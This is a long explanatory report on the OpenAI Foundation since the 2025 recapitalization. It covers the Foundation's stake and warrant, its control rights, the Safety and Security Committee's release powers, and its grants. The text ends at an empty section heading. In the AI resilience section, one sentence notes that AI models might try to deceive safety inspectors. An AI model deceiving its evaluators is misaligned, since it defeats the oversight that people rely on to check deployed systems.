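# The OpenAI Foundation since the October 2025 recapitalization

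## How OpenAI's nonprofit came to own a quarter of the company, 2015 to October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its founders set it up in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a charity whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit took its present name on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that the law requires to pursue a stated public benefit as well as its shareholders' interests. After the change, the Foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares.

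The founders had expected to fund OpenAI with donations. By 2018 computing power had become too expensive for that, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. So in 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. The nonprofit moved assets into the subsidiary in return for a capped stake of its own. It would also receive any profit above the caps, so most of the money would go to the nonprofit if AGI turned out to be as lucrative as its builders hoped.

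In November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, who soon returned, and five new independent directors joined the board over the following months. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, describes the nonprofit's remaining role as that of a minority shareholder.

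In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI. On 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the board reversed itself and said the nonprofit would stay in control and also become a large shareholder. It did not yet say how large the stake would be.

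### The exchange

The caps had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. OpenAI told the attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. OpenAI also risked losing $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank if it did not restructure by the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*. The other owners therefore badly wanted the nonprofit to give up its claim on everything above their caps.

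The October 2025 recapitalization replaced all the old claims with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group. The Foundation gave up its right to the profits above the caps in exchange for shares and a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares later if a condition is met. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the split at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and other investors.

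OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft's 27% stake, which Fortune reported was worth around $135 billion, implies the same valuation.

### How the warrant works

OpenAI has described the warrant only in outline. It lasts 15 years, until October 2040, and has a set price, apparently ten times the share price when the recapitalization closed. The Foundation receives additional shares only if a share is worth more than the set price when the term ends, and it receives more of them the further the share price is above the set price.

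It grows because the warrant is a right to buy shares at the set price. If that price is $1,000, the right is worth $250 a share when the market price is $1,250, and $1,000 a share when the market price is $2,000. OpenAI's wording suggests that the Foundation would take this gain in shares and pay no cash, as warrant holders often do. If so, it would receive N × (P − K) / P shares, where N is the number of shares under the warrant, K is the set price and P is the final market price.

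To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a share cost $100 at closing, the set price is $1,000, and the warrant covers 10 million shares.

| Share price after 15 years | Gain per share covered | Total gain | Shares received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | none | none | none |
| $1,250 | $250 | $2.5 billion | 2 million |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $10 billion | 5 million |
| $4,000 | $3,000 | $30 billion | 7.5 million |

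When the price rises 60%, from $1,250 to $2,000, the total gain quadruples. If the price rises only ninefold over 15 years, the warrant is worthless.

OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers, the exact price set in it, or the method of settlement. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose the warrant's economics immediately.

The condition is based on the price of one share, although OpenAI also loosely calls it a "valuation milestone". A company can raise its total valuation by selling new shares for cash without raising the price of existing ones. If OpenAI had issued no new shares, ten times the share price would mean a valuation of $5 trillion. Because it has since sold new shares, the valuation would have to be higher.

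The timing is not entirely clear. Not For Private Gain reads the condition as a tenfold rise in the share price at any point within the 15 years, and warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. OpenAI's explanation refers to the price at expiration, which would make a brief peak in, say, 2032 irrelevant. The concern applies under either reading, but a condition that depends on the price in 2040 gives the nonprofit less reason to rush a particular model's release.

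### What the stake has been worth

Until the recapitalization, the nonprofit looked tiny in its tax filings. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists one employee, $14.7 million in total assets and about $14.0 million in net assets at the end of the year. The New York Times obtained the next return, the first to cover the recapitalization, in December 2026. At the end of 2025, the Foundation had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, a total of $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

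The rise from $14 million to $167 billion exaggerates what the nonprofit gained that year. It already owned its claim on profits above the caps in January 2025, but its 2024 return listed total assets of only $14.7 million, so the return clearly did not count that claim at anything near its market value. Much of the rise came from converting the claim into an asset that accountants could price.

The $26.8 billion of "rights" is very probably the warrant. OpenAI announced only two kinds of holding for the Foundation in October 2025, shares and the warrant, and IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, describes the $167 billion as equity and warrants. If so, the warrant was already valued at almost a fifth as much as the shares, even though it pays nothing unless they rise tenfold. This suggests that it covers a great many shares, that whoever valued it considered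 enormous growth a real possibility, or both.

In 2026 OpenAI Group sold new shares, which reduced the Foundation's percentage of the company, though the value of its stake rose. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which is the company's value before the new cash. OpenAI (2026) reported that the round closed on 31 March at $122 billion, bringing the company's value to $852 billion. The new investors bought 122/852 of the company, or 14.3%, so every earlier owner kept 85.7% of their former percentage, and the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. Issuing the new shares did not reduce the value of that stake, because 26% of $730 billion and 22.3% of $852 billion are both about $190 billion.

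That percentage is an estimate, since OpenAI's announcement of the round gave no new figure for the Foundation. It is consistent with Converge Digest's *OpenAI Raises $110B, Locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI Capacity*, which put the stake at more than $180 billion after the February announcement. The stake could be higher than estimated because $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Until OpenAI issues those shares, the Foundation's stake would be closer to 23.2%. The stake could also be lower, since The Decoder (2026) relayed a report that the Foundation could sell several billion dollars' worth of its own shares in the round to reduce dilution for other owners. Each $5 billion sold would have reduced its stake by about 0.6 of a percentage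 point.

Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that the company raised another $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The sale was too small to dilute existing shareholders much. If the Foundation sold nothing and employees received few new shares, it now owns between 22% and 23% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $275 billion to $290 billion. The warrant is further from its share-price target than the valuation suggests. The company is worth two and a half times what it was when the recapitalization closed, but the share price has only a little more than doubled, because part of the increase is cash from new investors.

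All of this wealth is on paper, because OpenAI Group's shares are not yet publicly traded. The company plans a listing in 2027, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The Foundation's control does not shrink when its percentage stake does, because its right to appoint the company's directors comes from Class N shares, a separate class of stock that only the Foundation holds.

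One proposal could still substantially reduce the Foundation's stake. OpenAI has suggested that several AI companies give the Trump administration 5% of their equity, and Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that OpenAI had not said whether its 5% would be new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. New shares would dilute all owners alike, but if the full 5% came from the Foundation, it would lose more than a fifth of its holding.

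### Was the nonprofit fairly paid?

Critics object to what the nonprofit gave up. Under the old terms, it had a small ordinary interest, about 2% according to press reports in 2023, and a claim to all profit above the caps on everyone else's returns. OpenAI had once presented those caps as the guarantee that outsized profits from AGI would benefit humanity. Not For Private Gain would be pleased if the 26% stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of the old claim, based on the financial projections OpenAI shows its investors. The group thinks this is unlikely, and says that if they fall short, "it is a loss for the public". Eyes on OpenAI, a broader coalition of more than 60 organizations, had also campaigned out of fear that the public would lose assets built up for its benefit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other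 Nonprofits on Edge*.

Whether the nonprofit is better off under the new terms depends on how much the company eventually pays its owners. Let V be the total it will ever pay them, and C the most that the capped owners could have taken under the old terms. Under those terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing until V passed C, and V − C after that. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26 × V from the first dollar. (This ignores the warrant, the nonprofit's small capped stake and later dilution.) The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. The Foundation is better off with its shares if V is below that level, and far worse off if V is much higher. To use invented figures again, if the caps had added up to $1 trillion and the company paid out $5 trillion, the old claim would have brought $4 trillion, while the new shares would bring $1.3 trillion.

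The exchange therefore gave the charity more if OpenAI has ordinary success, and less if it has the extraordinary success the caps were designed for. The warrant offsets part of that loss, since it also pays only after enormous growth. How much it offsets depends on the number of shares it covers, and the point beyond which the charity would have done better under the old structure depends on the caps. OpenAI has disclosed neither the number of shares nor the current details of the caps.

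OpenAI's answer is partly about procedure. The nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously, and the attorneys general of both states examined the plan and chose not to oppose it. The attorneys general's review is the strongest evidence of the three. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that his office had investigated for a year and a half and had won concessions to keep charitable assets to their intended purpose. But his statement was about how the Foundation must use its assets, and it included no finding that $130 billion and a warrant were the right price. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence, because all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also to sit on the company's board. OpenAI mentions the advisers but doesn't name them or give the value they put on the old claim.

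A better argument for OpenAI's side is that the old claim was never going to be worth its face value, because a company that investors would not fund would not have produced profits above any cap. The new shares are also useful much earlier. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and on that basis announced an initial $25 billion commitment to philanthropy. Even Not For Private Gain, which still calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, conceded in September 2026 that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending sooner.

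The nonprofit got much more than it might have. In January 2025, press reports put its prospective stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used. After nine months of pressure and negotiation, it had 26% and the warrant. Outsiders cannot tell from the published terms whether this matched what it gave up. The tax return's $26.8 billion is the first public figure for what appears to be the warrant, and no figure is public yet for the claim on profits above the caps.

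## What the October 2025 agreements let the Foundation control

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors with one vote per share, so an owner of 26% can be outvoted in every election. The Foundation's Class N shares, however, give it the right to choose OpenAI Group's directors. Its ordinary shares are worth a lot of money but add little to its control.

Two agreements describe what the Foundation controls. One is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The other is a Statement of No Objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the statement's conditions. California supervises charities that hold assets there. In Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this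 case all of humanity.

Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the two documents paragraph by paragraph, and they are largely the same. California's version mainly adds provisions about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state. The paragraph numbers below are California's.

### Appointing and removing directors

Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also gives the Foundation's board the power to remove them, but omits the word "sole" because shareholders can remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders do so by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of OpenAI Group's board in any twelve months.

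The Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote, which makes a removal hard to pass. At closing, the other owners held 74% of the shares. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes no, the holders of about 90% of those other shares have to vote yes. Microsoft held 27% of all shares, so no removal could pass if Microsoft and the Foundation both opposed it. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to an estimated 22% or 23%, which lowers the share of other owners' votes needed to roughly 86%.

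Shareholders who won such a vote still could not choose the new directors. If they removed three of the nine, the Foundation would fill the three seats. Not For Private Gain nonetheless argues that the rule weakens the Foundation, because investors could use it to remove directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

OpenAI Group's own directors decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk. By this account, the October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors to fire the chief executive, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, that majority may be able to get around this requirement by replacing the company directors who are protecting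 the chief executive and letting the new board vote.

### Decisions that need the Foundation's approval

Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to do any of six things:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its certificate that states the mission
- agree to or complete a "deemed liquidation event" or a sale of the group's material assets
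- issue more Class N shares
- create or issue other stock that votes in elections of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares, such as those it issues in acquisitions
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

"Deemed liquidation event" is a term from venture capital contracts, usually for a merger or sale that transfers control of a company. Most of the other items stop OpenAI Group from weakening the Foundation's control indirectly, for instance by merging into a new company whose certificate gives the Class N shares fewer rights.

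The agreements give the Foundation control over few ordinary business decisions. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control. Now OpenAI Group can set prices, lobby governments and sign data center contracts without asking the Foundation, unless the matter concerns safety and security.

The Foundation also lost its special authority over AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. The nonprofit's board was also to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the new terms with Microsoft, an independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after OpenAI reaches AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may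 move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### The safety rules

The directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Under Paragraph 8, however, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's certificate.

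A director who voted to release a risky model because a delay would reduce revenue would therefore break the rule. The rule applies less clearly to a director who argues that the mission itself requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals. That argument is about the mission, so the rule does not exclude it, even though it may lead to the same vote.

The Foundation's main means of control is its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety practices across OpenAI as it develops and releases models. Paragraph 9 requires the SSC to remain a committee of the Foundation. Because a Foundation committee has no automatic authority inside OpenAI Group, the two organizations must also sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. The scope of this right must match the practice before the recapitalization. The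 SSC's authority dates from a board resolution of 15 September 2024. California's attorney general receives the contract and any material amendment to it. OpenAI has not published the contract or the resolution.

Paragraph 10 bars the SSC's chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, from serving on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter can attend all meetings of the board and its committees but cannot vote. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get on safety and security.

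OpenAI also has a policy, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Under paragraph 11, the SSC can overrule such policies. It can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the model's release. This wording refers only to release, and the published terms don't make clear whether the SSC can also stop a training run or the internal use of a dangerous model.

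Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, found it unusual for a minority owner to oversee a company in this way. In LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, he said the deal gives the SSC a "pretty active role", but that its effect will depend on who the members are and how close they are to OpenAI.

### Staff, information and notice

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum entitles the Foundation to call on OpenAI Group's employees, models, research and intellectual property, free of charge, as far as it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. On paper this is one of the strongest terms in the memorandum, because OpenAI Group has no right to withhold information the Foundation reasonably needs to oversee it.

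Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like the SSC's chair, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware law does not require this of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

Under paragraph 18 of the memorandum with California's attorney general, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these plans at the Foundation's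 expense. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

### If the SSC wants to hold back a model

Suppose OpenAI Group's staff conclude that a finished model passes the Preparedness Framework and management wants to release it next week, but the SSC believes the tests missed a serious cybersecurity risk.

The SSC must first learn of the risk. Kolter sees what the company's directors see, and the Foundation can demand staff and access to the model to run further tests. The SSC then decides whether to halt the release. Its members may consider only the mission, and they can halt the release even if the model passed the company's thresholds.

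Management might reply that the risk concerns product quality rather than safety, which would put it outside the SSC's authority. The published terms do not name anyone to settle that dispute, though the unpublished contract may. If management accepts that the risk is a safety issue, nothing in the memorandum lets OpenAI Group's board overrule the SSC, and the mission-only rule applies to the company's directors too. If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could enforce the contract or replace the directors, and the attorneys general could go to court.

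The SSC is more vulnerable to the Foundation's board. The memorandum does not prevent the Foundation's directors from replacing the SSC's members, including its chair, as long as the new chair does not sit on the company's board. The directors could also narrow the SSC's authority, after giving California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. A majority that wanted the model released could try either, although its members would still owe their duties to the mission and could face a lawsuit. The memorandum also does not specify how many SSC votes a halt requires, how long a halt can last, or whether the public must be told.

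### If a buyer offers to acquire the company

If a large technology company bought every share of OpenAI Group that the Foundation does not own, directly from the shareholders, it would hold more than three-quarters of the company but could not appoint a single director. It could remove a third of the board each year, but the Foundation would refill the seats. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was already considering this kind of defense, in the form of special voting rights for the nonprofit, to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

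A serious buyer would therefore negotiate with OpenAI Group's board. Its directors may weigh the price alongside the mission, except on safety and security issues. If they favor the sale, they need the Foundation's written approval before the company signs a binding agreement. The Foundation must notify the attorneys general 21 days before it consents. In California, that period starts only once the notice contains all the material facts.

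Neither attorney general has a veto under these terms. The Foundation could agree to the sale unless one of them persuaded a court to stop it, for instance by arguing that the Foundation's directors were neglecting their duties to the mission.

Its directors would then have to weigh the hundreds of billions of dollars that the sale could bring the Foundation for charity against the possible loss of its control of OpenAI. Paragraph 5 of the memorandum obliges them to further the mission but gives no guidance on how to compare the two. The published terms also don't oblige a buyer to keep the SSC's approval right, so the Foundation would have to bargain for that as a condition of the sale.

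### Objections to the terms

At almost every step in both cases, the people checking the company's decision are the people who made it. All of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the agreements took effect. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, also joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In the sale, directors on both boards would vote once as company directors, who may consider the price, and again as charity directors, who must serve the mission. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters, whose report LAist republished, that the arrangement has "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

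OpenAI designed the overlap deliberately, arguing that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success advance together. The argument has some merit, because a separate board would meet less often with the people who run the company, and two boards that disagreed could give staff contradictory instructions. But Kolter's position weakens it. As SSC chair he has the most sensitive job of any director, and he has full access to the company's board without being a member of it. If this arrangement works for him, it could work for other directors.

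The attorneys general responded to the problem with the second Foundation-only director and annual training on the directors' separate duties, given by outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. It argued that if most of them were loyal mainly to the company, the appointment power would primarily protect them from large investors such as Microsoft and do little for the public.

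Another objection is that outsiders cannot tell how far "safety and security" extends, such as whether it covers a military contract. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Paragraph 8 includes all actions and decisions of the SSC's members in that role, which suggests that whatever the SSC properly takes up is covered. A loose definition may help the SSC, because the company has no closed list to cite when arguing that a matter is excluded, but it also makes failures hard to prove. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune (2026) that neither organization's mission explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

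The Foundation can also give up its control, because paragraph 2 lets its board decide to relinquish the Class N shares. The Foundation has the appointment power and the six approval rights only as long as it holds those shares. The memorandum does not place that condition on the SSC's powers. Giving up the shares would very probably count as a change of control and trigger the 21 days' notice, but here too the attorneys general would have to go to court to prevent it.

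This matters more now that OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had confidentially submitted a draft of its listing documents. A listing would not by itself require the Foundation to give up anything. Meta and Alphabet are both listed, and their founders control them through special shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force after a listing.

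Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, considers the arrangement "illusory" and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The nonprofit did try to impose its will that month by firing Sam Altman, but the staff revolted and he returned. That failure is stronger support for Weissman's conclusion than a lack of evidence, because the board had more legal power then than it does now. However, the agreements do add duties that outsiders can enforce, and Kolter testified in 2026 that the SSC had formally delayed two models.

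*The OpenAI governance transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much more favorable. It calls the concessions highly unusual in corporate governance and describes the SSC as a stronger safeguard than anything that binds OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It also predicts that the two boards will become truly independent of each other, which the agreements do not require.

Not For Private Gain reached a mixed verdict in November 2025. It found the outcome still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but "a substantial improvement" on the plan of December 2024. Its comparison shows how much depends on the starting point:

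| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit controls the company | Yes, at management level | No | Through safety approvals and power over directors |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| "Stop-and-assist" promise | Yes | No by default | Yes, through the Charter |

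The last row refers to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI Group must publish under paragraph 4. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain also welcomed it, but noted that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate.

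Not For Private Gain worried more about the SSC's capacity, because its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. It urged the Foundation to give the SSC full-time staff and outside experts, and to appoint its own chief executive, independent of OpenAI Group. Paragraph 13 entitles the Foundation to the company's help, but the Foundation's directors have to ask for it.

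## What the Foundation has funded, October 2025 to December 2026

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its name for preparing society for the risks of more capable AI. It set no deadline. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (December 2025) noted that the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would give the money away. In June 2026 OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, gave the timing only as "in the years ahead". Without a timeline, the pledge doesn't show how much the Foundation will spend each year, so the smaller sums it has announced since then are more informative.

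Those sums include pledges, approved grants and payments. A pledge is a promised total, often made before the recipients are known. An approved grant has a recipient and an amount, but the Foundation may pay it in installments over several years, and the grantee can spend only what has been paid.

### The People-First AI Fund

The Foundation's first grants went to community groups, a cause outside the $25 billion pledge. The grants grew out of the work of the Nonprofit Commission, a panel that advised OpenAI and included the labor leader Dolores Huerta. According to Fortune (2026), the commission recommended that OpenAI give its nonprofit much more money and consult communities about how AI affects them. OpenAI promised $50 million in July 2025, and the nonprofit launched the People-First AI Fund that September. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied.

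The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* confirms that the first wave, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000. EconoTimes reported that the Foundation's 2025 tax return shows about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations, so the fund accounts for nearly everything the Foundation gave that year. The remaining $9.5 million went to five health organizations and a journalism institute in spring 2026, in much larger grants. The health organizations include Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven, and Every Cure, which uses AI to score about 3,000 approved drugs against some 18,500 diseases in search of new uses.

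In October 2026 the Foundation awarded another $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). The average grant rose to about $307,000. This round focused on community support services, arts organizations and local journalism. JustFix in New York is exploring tools that help renters understand rent records and deal with eviction, and Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make the state legislature's records easier to search.

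The grants are unrestricted, so a recipient can spend the money on any part of its charitable work. Many funders instead approve a budget for one project and expect the grantee to account for each item. Merrick Community Services, a 2025 grantee in St. Paul, told MPR News that AI could save its staff time on data entry and reports to funders (*Twin Cities nonprofits land funding from OpenAI’s new philanthropic arm*, 2025). Merrick could also use the grant to pay a caseworker.

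The fund is also "product-agnostic". Grantees can use ChatGPT, a rival's product or no AI at all.

### The $1 billion plan

In March 2026, Bret Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. Some of that money would count toward the $25 billion. Taylor did not say whether "invest" meant approving grants or paying them.

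The Foundation hired its first program leaders at the same time. Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, joined to lead life sciences. Zaremba took over AI resilience after more than a decade at OpenAI, where he started the team behind what became its reasoning models, according to the technology newsletter Sources. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, joined in April to run a program for civil society.

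### Alzheimer's disease and public data

The Foundation's first large science program was AI for Alzheimer's. In April 2026, Trefethen wrote in *AI for Alzheimer's* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions. More than 100 Alzheimer's drugs have gone into clinical trials since 2000, and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen attributes this to the disease's many interacting causes, including genetic risks, misfolded proteins and inflammation, which researchers have struggled to study together. He hopes AI can make sense of them.

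The program has five parts:

- The Arc Institute will work on a causal map of the disease. Its researchers alter human tissue models, such as lab-grown brain "organoids", measure the effects, train an AI model on the results, and use the model to choose the next experiment.
- The Institute for Protein Design will design new drugs with AI, and neuroscientists at Mass General Brigham will help test them.
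- EvE Bio and others will build open datasets on what drugs do and how the disease progresses.
- Researchers at UCSF will look for biomarkers, such as proteins in the blood, that allow earlier diagnosis and show sooner whether a drug is working.
- Other researchers will test off-patent treatments, such as lithium orotate and an older shingles vaccine.

Charitable funding is easiest to justify for the off-patent trials, because no company can earn back the cost of testing a drug that anyone may sell. These trials are still unlikely to succeed. Bruce Yankner of Harvard, who studies lithium orotate, says it restored memory in mice, but he only hopes that it will do the same in people.

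The same gap between public value and private profit is the reason for Public Data for Health, which began in September 2026 with more than $125 million in grants. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that many of the remaining medical breakthroughs will need new observations as well as better models, and that some valuable datasets will never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them.

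The first example is OpenADMET. ADMET stands for absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity, which describe what the body does to a drug and whether the drug harms it. About 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because these properties are hard to predict. OpenADMET will measure them for many small molecules and publish the data. It will also run blinded competitions, in which entrants predict results before the organizers release them.

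To see why the market might not fund this, suppose the dataset costs $30 million and would save each of 40 drug companies $2 million. It is worth $80 million in total, but no company would spend $30 million to save $2 million. The companies could share the cost, but each would do better by letting the others pay and then downloading the data for free. A company that made the measurements alone would probably keep them secret, and its rivals would have to repeat the work. University labs don't do enough of this work either, since most of them study particular diseases.

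The AI system AlphaFold2 is a good precedent. It learned to predict protein shapes using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and a blinded contest confirmed its accuracy. But a drug's path through the body is more complicated than a protein's shape, so the data may help less.

The other two published examples are CTD Commons, which will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of abandoned drugs, and a University of North Carolina project on personalized cancer vaccines. Vaccine designers now predict a tumor's surface targets from its genetic sequence. The university's researchers will measure those targets directly in hundreds of tumors and test how strongly patients' immune systems react to them.

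### AI resilience

Zaremba's theory starts from the history of general purpose technologies. Electricity brought fires and electrocutions when it reached cities in the 1880s. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories made it safe. Zaremba expects AI to need a similar set of protections, but within years instead of decades. He now considers alignment, the technical problem of getting models to do what people intend, only one part of making AI beneficial. OpenAI's early team, he writes, thought that making AI beneficial depended mainly on alignment.

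The analogy with electricity suits accidents and misuse better than model safety because AI models, unlike electricity, might try to deceive inspectors, as Zaremba acknowledges. He lists four initial areas: model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. In model safety, he wants to fund independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking deployed models, and alignment research. In cybersecurity, he wants to help important organizations that can't afford the defenses large companies buy.

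Much less is public about the grants. Zaremba wrote in a June essay that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants and would soon share the details. In October, the Foundation's home page still linked to that essay as the latest news on AI resilience. In early November, none of the ten most recent posts on its news page had a headline announcing these grants.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the Foundation. Its detection team sequences all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can detect pathogens that aren't on any list of known threats. The grant should cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three and extend the swab program to three more cities. If an outbreak doubled every four days, an alert eleven days earlier would come when there were about one-seventh as many cases.

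SecureBio also tests AI models for biological risks, so taking money from the OpenAI Foundation creates a potential conflict of interest. The grant can pay only for detection work, and it places no limits on what SecureBio publishes. The team that evaluates models has its own leadership and budget. These protections are sensible, but SecureBio may still hesitate to embarrass OpenAI if it hopes for another $17 million from the Foundation.

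The Foundation has not publicly named a recipient in child safety or model safety. The company, not the Foundation, funded related research. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) announced $5 million for research on teenagers, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an international research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute.

### Jobs and civil society

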